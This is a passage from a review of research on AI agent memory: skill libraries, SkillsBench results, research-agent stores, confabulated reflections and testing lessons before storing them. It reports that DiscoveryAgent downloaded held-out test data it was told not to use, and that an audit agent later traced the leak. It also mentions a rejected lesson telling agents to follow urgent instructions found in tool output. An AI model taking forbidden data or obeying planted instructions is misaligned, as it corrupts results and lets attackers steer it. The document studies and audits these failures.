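To measure how well the memories transferred, the researchers ran two tests on each type. In the first, they built the memory from all the tasks and then tested the agent on those same tasks. In the second, the agent worked through the tasks in order, with memory only from earlier ones. Accuracy was lower in the second test, by 22.3 points for code and 5.6 points for text. These drops don't measure transfer alone, because the second test starts with an empty store and part of each drop comes from having less memory. A tool built from a task may also contain much of that task's solution, which would inflate code's accuracy in the first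 test.

Still, code may transfer less well than written advice. An agent can ignore or adapt bad advice, but a faulty function repeats its fault every time the agent calls it. For example, an agent that reads "start at 0.0003" can choose another learning rate for a larger network, but if it calls a function with 0.0003 fixed inside, it gets that rate regardless of the network's size.

The system the researchers built from these findings, also called Metis, first stores everything as text, with separate entries for facts about the environment, plans, and pitfalls. Each pitfall entry records a trigger, a mistake and its consequence. Only plans can become code, so warnings about what to avoid stay in text that a person can read. Once the agent has selected the same plan a set number of times, a model writes a tool from the plan and the wording of the related tasks. The model doesn't see the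 trajectories, because they contain false starts and details that apply to only one task. Each tool must suit at least two structurally different tasks.

On a development set of about 60 tasks, the agent completed 56.1% without memory, 60.2% with code alone, 62.3% with text alone and 66.7% with the full system. The gap between text and code is about one task. When the system wrote code after every task instead of waiting for a plan to recur, the agent completed 63.2%, and building the memory took 11.6 million tokens instead of 7.9 million, so waiting seems worthwhile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the memories, while the agent ran on the older GPT-4o. As with ExpeL, some of the improvement over no memory could come from the stronger model's own knowledge.

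### From functions to skill folders

Many current agents use the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025. Each skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent uses the description to decide whether a skill is relevant, then opens the instructions and runs any scripts it needs. Whoever writes the skill can also explain the reasons for the code and its limits, which bare code omits.

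*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million of these skills, although some may appear in more than one of its sources. Of the 767,430 folders that could be downloaded, 59.9% contained a single file, and Python scripts made up only 6.9% of all files. Most skills today are therefore closer to ACE's written advice than to Voyager's programs. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers and found six meanings of "skill", including functions, written heuristics, folders and changes to a model's weights.

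A skill folder also doesn't necessarily record anything its user has learned, because people share skills through online marketplaces. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers put nearly 1,200 malicious skills on one marketplace and used them to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Skills written by experts and by agents

SkillsBench tests whether skill folders help agents complete 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and it checks each result automatically. People with relevant expertise supplied the curated skills, and reviewers rejected any that gave away answers. Across 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues chose the curated skills from the top quarter by quality, so ordinary skills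 would probably help less.

For three of these combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

Self-written skills lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite, and by much more in the current version.

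The agents had almost no experience to learn from, so this test doesn't show that agents are bad at learning from experience. In one session, an agent read the task, looked around the environment and wrote the skills, under the instruction "Do not solve the task directly". A fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills. The first agent normally had no trajectory or verdict to work from and no failed attempt to explain. The test mostly measures whether a model can turn its general knowledge into useful instructions, which is a different ability from what Reflexion or Voyager relies on.

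Li and colleagues examined 12 trajectories to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of them, all from Codex or Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In one Claude run, the skill-writing session was not supposed to solve the task, so it saved a correct 3D file in a temporary folder. Writing the skill then used up the time for the real attempt. In another task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. Its self-written skill specified millimetres as the scan's unit and converted the units accordingly. The agent ran the script without questioning it and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. This last case is less clear because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation too.

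The audit doesn't fully explain the losses, because an agent that never opens its skills should do about as well as an agent without any, not 11 points worse. Li and colleagues also chose the audited trajectories for their extreme differences between conditions, so unused skills may be less common overall.

The clearest success for a self-written skill was no better evidence of learning. The agent had worked in the same environment that the test would inspect, and its skill named the exact components to repair. The skill gave the answer to one task and contained little that would carry over to another.

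Even skills curated by human experts lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed a heavy procedure when a simple one would have worked, and others displaced a better method the agent would have chosen on its own. Li and colleagues attribute this to the experts not stating the skills' limits. They recommend that every skill include an applicability condition and a lighter alternative.

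Skills that models write from documents also seem to help little. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, tested five methods that generate skills from code repositories and long documents. Without skills, their agent solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With generated skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on the repository tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on the document tasks. The models again wrote the skills from reading about a procedure, without seeing the tests.

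### Does checking a skill make it useful?

Voyager and Metis both improved with skills that models wrote, and both wrote them after attempts at real tasks. They also checked a program before storing it, which is the leading explanation for why such skills work. Li's survey likewise identifies admission and repair as repeatedly important. But the checks differ a great deal:

| System | What a skill must pass | What could still get through |
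|---|---|---|
| Voyager | A critic judges that the program completed its task | A program that works only in the conditions where the agent wrote it |
| Metis | The plan recurs, the tool suits at least two different tasks, and the code compiles | A tool that compiles but returns a wrong result |
| SAGE | The function runs without an error | A function that runs but does the wrong thing |
| SkillsBench, self-written | No required check | Any mistake |

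*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, which is a useful test of this explanation because its check is simple. While working on an AppWorld task, the agent writes a function and calls it immediately. If the function runs without an error, the system saves it for later tasks.

SAGE also trains the model to write and use such functions. The model first imitates successful trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Then comes reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent attempts two similar tasks in a row, with functions from the first available in the second. If r₁ and r₂ are its ordinary scores, from 0 to 1, the rewards are:

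R₁ = r₁ + 1, if both tasks succeed and the second uses a function from the first; otherwise R₁ = r₁

R₂ = r₂ + 1, if the second task succeeds and uses a function from the first; otherwise R₂ = r₂

During training, a function earns a bonus only if the agent reuses it in a successful attempt. This is stricter than requiring the function to run without an error, although the agent might have succeeded at the second task without it.

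Wang, Yan and colleagues tested the model at each stage with its library and with an empty one. AppWorld groups similar tasks into scenarios of three, and an agent completes a scenario only if it succeeds at all three.

| Stage | Library | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Full | 30.7% | 19.6% | 13.4 |
| Before training | Empty | 34.7% | 14.9% | 16.4 |
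| After imitation | Full | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 |
| After imitation | Empty | 54.8% | 39.9% | 13.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | Full | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | Empty | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |

Before training, the agent completed fewer tasks with the library than without it, even though every stored function had run. The difference is close to the variation between runs, but there is no sign that checking whether functions run was enough to raise the success rate on individual tasks. The functions themselves may have been faulty, since a function can add up the wrong payments without producing an error. Wang, Yan and colleagues instead suspect that the untrained model used its functions badly. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

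After reinforcement learning, the library added only 0.6 percentage points to the share of tasks completed, but it added 5.9 points to the share of scenarios completed and cut the number of steps by about a quarter. The stored functions seem to help mainly with repeating a success reliably and in fewer steps. The test was favourable to the library because the agent received functions only from the same scenario. When the agent had to search the whole library by comparing functions with the task, it completed 66.3% of tasks, fewer than with no library.

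With an empty library, SAGE's score on individual tasks rose from 34.7% to 71.4% after training. Nearly all of its improvement on these tasks is therefore in the model's weights, where an overseer can't see it by reading the library.

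## What do automated research systems write down?

A research project can run for days and fill the context window many times over, so the agent needs notes just to continue its work. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, was an early attempt to take a research idea through to a written paper. Its coding assistant planned a list of experiments and ran them in order. After each one, it wrote up the result in the style of an experimental journal and revised its plan. After at most five experiments, it wrote the paper from the journal and the figures.

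That journal served a single paper. Four systems from 2026 keep larger stores, which their designers want the agent to learn from.

### Four stores and their readers

*AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSci as a system for the whole research process, from reading the literature to answering reviewers. It keeps its records as linked text pages, much like a wiki, with ten fixed page types. Six types hold long-term knowledge: topics, papers, background, concepts, methods and researchers. The other four track the current project's ideas, experiments, manuscripts and reviews. Each project page has a state. For example, an idea starts as "proposed", moves to "testing" and ends as "tested", "validated" or "failed".

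*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in rounds, testing one hypothesis per round. A human scientist can choose or rewrite each hypothesis, or leave the choice to the system. A director agent then tests the hypothesis by sending queries to other agents, which write code or search the literature. The system keeps separate memories for different agents. Its *empirical memory* reports the findings so far to the director and the agent that proposes hypotheses. Its *procedural memory* describes the existing code to the analysis agent, which starts every query with an empty context window.

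*Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works mainly on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check, such as fitting pentagons into the smallest possible triangle. It stores lessons, which are findings for later reuse, and *dead ends*, which are failed approaches with the reasons for abandoning them. At the end of each session, the agent also writes a handover note on the current state and the next steps.

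Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, use evolutionary search, in which worker agents write variants of a program, software scores them, and the better ones become the starting points for more variants. Organon's lasting record has four parts:

history = (current candidates, records of all candidates, workers' findings, revisions the agent made to itself)

The agent can't change how the task is officially scored, and the history survives every revision. It can redesign almost everything else during the search, including how its memory selects and presents this history. It revised its memory on all 21 tasks in the study. On one programming-contest problem, for example, the memory began by only summarizing results and ended up selecting the topics for the workers to explore.

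| Store | Contents | Who writes it | Who reads it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSci | Linked pages on the literature and the current project | The agents at each stage | Agents at later stages, which see only selected pages | Checks on every new entry and periodic reorganisation |
| DiscoveryAgent, empirical memory | Findings from every round | Three agents that merge and shorten reports | The director, the hypothesis generator and the scientist | A merge after each round |
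| DiscoveryAgent, procedural memory | A short overview of the code and longer documentation | Two agents managed by the one that runs analyses | The agent that runs analyses | Updates as the code grows |
| Épi | Lessons, dead ends, handover notes and saved code | The agent, with reviews from a different model | Later sessions of the same agent | Updates as new evidence arrives |
| Organon | Programs, scores, findings and self-revisions | The agent, its workers and the scoring software | The agent and its workers | The agent redesigns the memory around a permanent history |

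### Checking and revising the entries

AutoSci has the strictest entry check. Ordinary software checks whether a new page has the right fields and links, and a separate reviewer agent judges whether the evidence supports the page and whether it agrees with the rest of the store. Each page gets a pass, a warning or a block, and blocked pages stay in quarantine until the problem is resolved. This is much stricter than ReasoningBank, where the agent's own verdict on an attempt was enough. However, the consistency check could count against a correct finding that contradicts an error already in the store.

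AutoSci also revises itself through three commands. One reorganises the store by archiving stale pages, compressing repetition and linking related entries. Another rewrites the system's skills when a failure or user correction keeps recurring. The third changes how groups of agents divide difficult steps. Each change creates a new version, so a person can in principle compare the system before and after.

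DiscoveryAgent's empirical memory adapts ACE's division of labour to avoid losing detail. An *integrator* merges the latest report into the existing memory, with instructions to keep every data point. An *analyzer* then marks passages that could be shorter and rates each cut as a low, medium or high risk to technical detail. A *refiner* makes only the low-risk cuts. The system saves the report before and after each merge, so a person can see what the merge removed.

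These saved versions let Queen and colleagues recover from a data leak. While building a predictor of how mutations affect proteins, the system downloaded held-out test data, which it had been instructed not to do. A separate *audit agent*, which searches the saved records for a scientist, traced the download to a particular round. The researchers restored the saved state from the end of Round 5, tightened the restrictions and reran the research from Round 6. Deleting one bad entry would probably not have been enough, because later findings and code could already have depended on the leaked data.

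### Findings outnumber judgments

The contents of these stores fall roughly into findings (what is true), procedures (how to do something) and judgments (what is worth trying). AutoSci and DiscoveryAgent mostly store findings.

Qian and colleagues print several pages from AutoSci's long-term memory, built for a project on GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. One page is about "repair-biased iterative refinement", meaning that a language model repeatedly revising a kernel mostly repairs broken code and rarely makes working code faster. With one such system, the share of kernels that compiled rose from 52.3% to 68.8% over repeated revisions, while the average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44 times. According to the page, this happens because an error message identifies a specific fault, whereas speed depends on decisions about the overall plan that the feedback doesn't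 reveal.

An agent could use this page, which AutoSci took from a published benchmark paper, to decide when to stop revising a kernel and start again, so the page comes close to judgment. AutoSci also took the other printed examples from existing sources, and they cover textbook background, methods from the literature and a researcher's profile. The page on the whole topic of kernel generation has a field for ideas the system has pursued, but the field is empty in the printed version. These pages are a good record of what the agent has read, rather than of what it has learned by trying things.

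DiscoveryAgent's findings come from its own experiments. In one project, a biologist used it to study which genes in immune cells are linked to autoimmune disease. In Round 2, the system found that the genes most likely to cause disease did not influence more genes than their neighbours on the chromosome did. In Round 5, it found that genes that both influence and respond to many others were more likely to be linked to autoimmune disease, with an odds ratio of 2.91. In Round 10, it found that this link did not hold in a different cell type. Each result narrows the options for what to try next but doesn't determine which one to choose.

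DiscoveryAgent often relies on a human scientist for judgment. It saves the hypothesis the scientist chose, its justification and any guidance for the round, so the record includes some of that judgment. In a study of home insurance, the economist had to keep correcting the agent between rounds because it drifted into causal claims when the task called for description. This suggests that the agent did not learn the economist's standards from its growing memory of findings, though nobody tested whether it would have learned them from a written lesson on the subject.

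Organon gives the clearest examples of judgment drawn from an agent's own attempts. On the contest problem Territory, the agent began to favour smaller edits after finding that edits of 20 to 140 lines had improved the program in 24 of 61 attempts, compared with 1 of 11 for larger edits. On another problem, combining two programs had raised scores by an average of 4.3 points over the parent program, compared with 0.5 for other kinds of change, so the agent doubled the share of attempts that combined programs.

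These are judgments about what is worth trying, with the evidence attached. They take effect as changes to the search software, so they also become procedures. An overseer who reads only the new rule learns that the agent prefers small edits, but must check the revision history to learn why. The evidence can also be limited, as with the eleven attempts at large edits.

Épi comes closest to giving judgment its own category, since a dead end is a decision to stop doing something. Its lessons can be findings or procedures, and Huang and colleagues want each lesson linked to the conditions and evidence that support it.

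### Recording a dead end

A list of failed approaches may be the most valuable thing a research agent stores. Papers seldom report failures, so a model is less likely to have learned about them in training than about successes. Recording a failure also takes very little space and can save days of computing.

How useful a record is depends on the reason it gives. Suppose the research agent from the earlier example writes "learning rate 0.001: dead end" after its run diverged. A later agent can't tell whether this applies to all networks or to one run with a corrupted batch of data. A better record would include how many times the agent tried, what else it ruled out, and what would justify another attempt.

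Épi goes some way towards this by keeping abandoned code. Each approach has its own *branch*, a separate line of saved versions, which is kept when the agent gives up on the approach. The agent can later return to an earlier version and continue in a different direction. A different model also reviews the scores, the approaches tried and the agent's interpretation of its progress, and later sessions can read this review. The reviewer might notice that the agent gave up too early, although it works from the material Épi supplies.

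In its biomedical project, AutoSci recorded a dead end along with a condition for reopening it. The system tried to find drug targets by considering chemical modifications of proteins. It simulated these modifications and found that their effect on its scoring model was no larger than chance, but the scoring model could not represent such modifications. AutoSci therefore recorded only that the idea failed with current scorers of this kind, and it turned the result into a benchmark for future scorers.

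The GPU project is less reassuring. AutoSci started with five ideas, removed one as a duplicate of existing work and chose one for full experiments. A diagram of the process shows two others dropped because their trial runs would have cost too much, and a third postponed because it would have used up the budget for the main experiment. Qian and colleagues explain that these outcomes were reconstructed from the hardware the chosen idea later used, and that no formal screening took place beforehand. A reader who saw only the diagram would think the agent had these reasons at the time.

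Summaries can also leave out the reasons. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SCION that keeps failure records in its memory. Its specialist agents leave the details of failed attempts in their own sessions and send summaries to the agent that coordinates the project. This keeps the coordinator's context window clear, but the coordinator, which decides what to try next, sees failures mostly through the specialists' summaries.

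In two examples from Organon, an agent corrected how it selected programs, and both corrections depended on a history that still contained the rejected work. On the contest problem Balancing by Balance, a rule for choosing survivors had the comparison backwards and kept the five weakest programs. After the agent found and fixed the mistake, it reused a program that the rule had thrown out, and the final winner descended from that program. On another problem, the agent discovered that large improvements came only from redesigning compact programs, which its rule of keeping the top scorers had been eliminating. It then began to protect the best compact program.

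### No test without the memory

None of the four teams ran its system without the memory to measure what the memory contributes. Queen and colleagues cite the cost of such tests, and Ahmed and colleagues leave them to future work. The ablation in AutoSci's GPU project removed the performance measurements that guided the agent's revisions, rather than the memory. With those measurements, the kernels were 1.58 times faster in one group of tasks and 1.22 times faster in a broader group. AutoSci's two projects were also in unrelated fields, so they don't show whether memory from one project helps with the next.

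The available comparisons are between whole systems. Perhaps the most informative one compares DiscoveryAgent, run without human guidance, with an ordinary coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue. The coding agent accumulated its own files but had none of DiscoveryAgent's memory design. On the protein task, the two systems' predictions had median correlations of 0.531 and 0.530 with the measured effects, a difference too small to detect. On classifying variable stars, DiscoveryAgent achieved a balanced accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 84.1% for the coding agent. The memory design may help, but these results show that an agent can do well without it.

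DiscoveryAgent's correlation on the protein task rose to 0.551 when a scientist chose the hypotheses. Queen and colleagues caution that the models and budgets also differed between runs, so the scientist's guidance may not explain the whole gain.

A lightweight version of Épi scored 53.96 on 30 algorithm-design tasks, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 51.21 with the same underlying model. Épi cost 64% as much to run. It could draw on lessons and dead ends, but it also had different instructions and budget rules, and each system attempted each task only once. Most of Épi's advantage came from programs that finished sooner. On solution quality alone, Codex did better on 61 of 119 instances and Épi on 18, so the higher score is weak evidence that Épi's memory led to better ideas.

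On 14 of Organon's 21 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the agent first revised itself. This is only limited support for self-revision, because the first revision typically came after four of up to 100 attempts, and most of the improvement would probably have come later anyway. The task of packing 26 circles into a square is a more direct example. The workers couldn't reproduce the best arrangement from its code alone, because the code's output depended on how long it ran. The agent began to store the arrangement as a list of numbers, a finding with no lesson attached, and a plateau of 17 attempts ended.

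Queen and colleagues did test what happens when a record is removed, but they took it from an auditor rather than from the research agent. They falsified 25 of 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on variable stars. An audit agent with the full research record identified the false claims with an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means finding them all with no false alarms. With only the report, it scored 0.268. The full record included code, data and every query, so the result supports keeping raw experience but provides little evidence about the condensed memory. In a small study with people, four reviewers with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, against 0.25 for four reviewers with only the paper and code. The second group was not allowed to use AI tools, which may account for part of the gap.

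Outsiders often can't do such an audit. Of 24 research systems in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

### Why research is harder than web tasks

An agent that shops on a simulated website can attempt hundreds of similar tasks and find out how it did on each. AutoSci, by contrast, took 27.3 hours to produce its GPU paper and 22.6 hours to produce its biomedical one, which an automated reviewer scored 6.3 and 5.8 out of 10. At that pace, a lesson about how to choose a research project would be tested against about one score a day, and nobody could tell which of the project's many decisions had led to that score.

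The projects also rarely repeat, because there is little reason to run one again once its experiment has worked. ExpeL could compare a failure and a success at the same task to narrow down the possible causes, but a research agent seldom has such a pair.

Then there is noise. When Organon worked on one GPU kernel, measurements of the same program varied by about 5% either way. The agent switched to ranking programs by the average of repeated measurements, and the best speedup rose from 3.29 to 5.93 times. To see how easily noise creates a false dead end, suppose that a new method really is 3% better than the old one, and that each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. If the agent measures both methods n times and compares the averages, the chance that the better method looks no better is

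P = Φ(−(3/5) × √(n/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one measurement of each method, P is about 34%. With four it is 20%, and it takes 16 to bring it below 5%. That is affordable if a measurement takes a second, but not if it means training a network for a day.

Small effects can also matter in combination. An astronomer and DiscoveryAgent tried 190 model configurations for estimating galaxy distances. Many of the techniques gave only marginal gains on their own, but the final model used parts of them. An agent that had recorded each marginal result as a dead end might never have combined them.

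Exact checking removes the noise but doesn't settle what counts as a dead end. Épi accepts a new result x only if

V(x) = 1 and Δ(x) ≥ δ

where V(x) = 1 means that the verifier finds the result valid, Δ(x) is the improvement over the best known result, and δ is a minimum improvement fixed in advance. A packing that passes this test proves that the agent's method worked. If no packing passes, that proves only that this agent didn't find one within its budget. The verifier therefore guarantees the recorded successes, while each dead end remains the agent's opinion.

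A mistaken dead end is also less likely to be corrected than a mistaken success. If an agent wrongly records that a method works, it will use the method again, and the resulting failures may expose the mistake. But it won't retest a method it has wrongly recorded as a failure, such as the learning rate of 0.001 in the earlier example. Sharing notes among several agents could make this worse, because one mistaken entry would turn all of them away from the method. Ahmed and colleagues raise a related concern about CORAL, an earlier system whose agents share notes and skills. They argue that shared experience can lead agents to follow the current leader and agree too soon.

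Even a careful process can let a bad conclusion through. In Round 3 of the immune-cell project, DiscoveryAgent had to group genes that share an evolutionary origin, and it did so by the first letters of their names. It treated all genes beginning with "CD" as relatives, although that prefix doesn't indicate shared ancestry. The mistake undermined the round's conclusion, and the researchers found it only in an audit after the research was finished. By then, the system had merged the Round 3 report into its memory and begun nine more rounds with that memory.

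## Do the lessons describe what really went wrong?

A lesson about a failure usually includes a claim about its cause, and the agent may have little evidence for that claim. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated home that was holding a hand towel when it tried to use other objects. The environment returned only "Nothing happens." The attempts failed because the agent's hand was full, but a reviewing model attributed the failure to the sink and the objects.

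This agent can return to an earlier point in the task while keeping its notes. Its early rollbacks didn't go back far enough to free its hand, so it kept failing and came to describe a cloth it needed as impossible to interact with in its notes. The fourth rollback went back far enough, but the agent immediately repeated the action that had caused the problem, even though it stated that this action was known to fail.

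### One failure, many explanations

A pass-or-fail verdict often can't settle which explanation is right. Suppose the research agent from the earlier example considers two explanations for its diverged run, a high learning rate (A) and a corrupted batch of data (B). By Bayes' rule,

P(A | failure) / P(B | failure) = [P(failure | A) / P(failure | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If either cause would have made the run fail, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the verdict is no evidence for one explanation over the other. The agent's diagnosis then depends on its prior expectations and any clues in the trajectory.

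In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models use those clues. They collected 1,821 attempts at six kinds of task, including household chores, text adventures and travel planning. Two AI models marked the main failures in each attempt, and a person settled their disagreements. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether anything had gone wrong, at which steps, and why.

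Both models answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but explaining the failure was much harder. Even when given the correct steps, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of failure 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%. Both models answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of attempts.

Explaining a failure can be difficult even when the trajectory is short. Travel-planning attempts averaged 6.5 steps. The steps GPT-4.1 pointed to had an average overlap of 0.95 out of 1 with the annotated ones, but its explanations of those failures scored only 0.29 out of 1. Newer models may do better, but the models tested are much stronger than those that wrote the original Reflexion notes.

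Huang, Cheng and colleagues also found that only fully correct reflections were strongly associated with avoiding the same failure later. This is a correlation, and some failures may be easier both to explain and to avoid. The finding still seems to conflict with ReasoningBank's results, where a less accurate judge barely affected the agent's scores. One possible explanation is that an agent can do well overall with many poor lessons, yet keep repeating the mistakes it misdiagnosed.

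### Memory confabulation

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) uses the term *memory confabulation* for a false diagnosis that an agent stores, rereads and acts on in later attempts. Unlike an ordinary hallucination, which may affect only one response, a confabulated note goes back into the prompt and can influence the next note.

They reanalysed published logs from Reflexion. The agent used gpt-3.5-turbo and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. On 50 of them, it failed at least once and wrote a reflection. To find notes that had stopped changing, Dixit and colleagues defined the *Reflection Repetition Rate*:

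RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

Software compares the wording of the notes and counts a near copy when their similarity is at least 0.85 out of 1. The RRR ranges from 0, when every note is new, to 1, when every note after the first is a near copy. Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory *frozen* when its RRR is at least 0.5, which was true of 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks, and none of them named the object the task was about.

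In one case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment repeated the correct task at the start of every attempt. In another case, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp but followed a search route from a different room's layout.

The RRR measures repetition and can't show that a note is false, since an agent could also repeat a correct one. Frozen tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the correlation between the RRR and the number of attempts was 0.81. Some of this correlation is built into the measure, because each failure adds a note and later notes have more earlier ones to resemble.

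Dixit and colleagues' test is also crude, because it counts any reflection that leaves out the target object as confabulated. A note that said "put down what you are holding first" would fail even if it were the right advice. The test would also miss a note that named the mug but blamed the wrong action. The tomato notes are clearly about the wrong task, but the figure of 0 out of 121 doesn't measure how often the agent misunderstood why it failed.

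### Did the false notes cause the failures?

The frozen tasks might have been hard, and repeated failure may have produced the bad notes. To check this, Dixit and colleagues reran all 16 tasks, wiping the memory before every attempt and setting a limit of ten attempts. The agent solved two tasks in one attempt each, though they had taken seven and eight attempts with its notes. It did not solve the other 14.

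The agent failed several more times in a row with notes, then succeeded immediately without them, which is reasonable evidence that the notes did harm on the two tasks. Luck probably played some part in the rerun, since the original agent also had no notes on its first attempt at each task and failed. There are only two such cases, and the researchers chose them from tasks that had already gone badly.

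They attribute the other 14 failures to the agent's lack of ability, but their figures for the original runs conflict. They report in one place that the agent with notes solved none of the 16 tasks, but elsewhere they list between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each one. The attempt counts seem more plausible, because Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. If they are right, the agent solved ten of the 14 tasks within ten attempts despite its false notes, while the agent without memory solved none of them. The notes might have helped in some other way, or the rerun might have used a different version of the model. Either way, the result doesn't establish that memory made no difference on those tasks.

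### Giving the agent better evidence

One remedy is to make the agent support its diagnosis with evidence. Du calls this *reflection grounding* and recommends that each reflection cite specific episodes. Dixit and colleagues had the agent quote the step that failed and the environment's response, explain the cause in one sentence, and then write a plan. This makes the note only slightly longer, and a person can check the quotation against the trajectory. With these notes, the agent solved the same two tasks as it had without memory, each in one attempt both times, so the notes showed no benefit.

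They then gave part of the model's job to a program, which searched the trajectory for actions that had produced "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating. The program put these failures in the prompt, and the model had to explain them and write a new plan.

| Setup on the 16 frozen tasks | Tasks solved in ten attempts | Reflections naming the right object | Average RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
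| gpt-3.5-turbo, original reflections | Conflicting figures | 0% | 0.64 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, memory wiped | 2 | None written | None |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, quoting the failed step | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, failures extracted by a program | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| gpt-4o-mini, ordinary reflections | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

Extraction made the notes far more relevant, but the agent solved only one more task than it did without memory. The new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, which could explain much of the rise from 0% to 86%. A list of failed actions also doesn't explain why they failed. The agent with the hand towel would have learned which actions produced "Nothing happens", but it would still have had to work out that its hand was full.

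The newer gpt-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, so the tomato problem may be specific to older models. But it made other mistakes. On one task, parts of its numbered plans ended up in its actions, which the environment rejected for nine attempts in a row.

Dixit and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that the feedback lacks detail. ALFWorld and WebShop report little more than success or failure, and the notes froze on 32% of the ALFWorld tasks and 82% of the WebShop tasks they analysed. On HumanEval, where unit tests identify the exact check that failed, the figure was 17%. More than half of the frozen WebShop notes described the mistake, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying the requirement the item failed to meet.

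The explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks differ in many other ways. Dixit and colleagues also report that 46% of HotpotQA questions were "frozen", but here the word means that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts, not that its notes repeated themselves.

Detailed feedback didn't solve the problem on HumanEval either. Dixit and colleagues gave the agent the failing check and the type of error on the four problems with frozen notes. It solved two of them, as many as before, though one of the two was different. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on the first try and wrote no notes for them. On the other two, all 18 reflections mentioned the error, yet the RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on one and from 0.50 to 1 on the other, so the agent could name an error without understanding its cause.

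ExpeL and one version of ReasoningBank compare several attempts, which provides a different kind of evidence. The comparison raised ReasoningBank's scores slightly, but higher scores don't show that the lessons were true, and two attempts can differ in dozens of ways. ReasoningBank also made five attempts at each task, which takes a lot of compute when each attempt means training a network.

### Lessons that are true but too broad

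A lesson can correctly describe the failure that produced it but still be wrong about when it applies. Tang, Gao and colleagues studied this in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) by adding one lesson at a time to an agent's memory. They compared the agent's scores with and without the lesson on the original task, on tasks that called for the same behaviour, on tasks that only looked similar, and on tasks the agent had already solved.

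Many lessons helped on tasks that called for the same behaviour but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons without clear conditions for when to use them did more harm than specific ones, both on these similar-looking tasks and on tasks the agent had already solved. Errors could build up when the agent stored a series of lessons, choosing each by whether it improved performance on the original task.

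One lesson, drawn from rescheduling a calendar event, was to edit the existing event instead of creating a new one whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This improved scores on suitable tasks by 10.4 percentage points. But the agent also followed the lesson when a user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder, and the lesson failed 3 of 16 tests designed to expose such mistakes.

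Tang and colleagues' system then narrowed the lesson to cases where exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. The narrower version failed none of the 16 tests and kept a gain of 7.6 points. The average drop on previously solved tasks also shrank, from 2.7 to 0.8 points. The original lesson was sound for the task that produced it, so checking it against that task's trajectory would not have revealed the problem.

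Adding conditions doesn't always fix a lesson. Another candidate lesson told an agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It saved time on some tasks but left the agent open to attackers who plant instructions there. It failed 5 of 16 tests, and the system rejected it because no simple condition separated the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

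Lessons can also fail to carry over. In BenchTrace, agents often couldn't apply a lesson from one part of a task to the same type of failure in another part, and sometimes did worse there. Adding conditions to a lesson helps keep agents from applying it where it would do harm, but too many conditions would make it of little use outside the attempt that produced it.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

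Tang and colleagues' system treats each new lesson as a hypothesis. The agent uses the lesson temporarily on eight tasks where it should help, 16 designed to make it fail, and 16 that the agent can already solve. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the system stores the lesson only if

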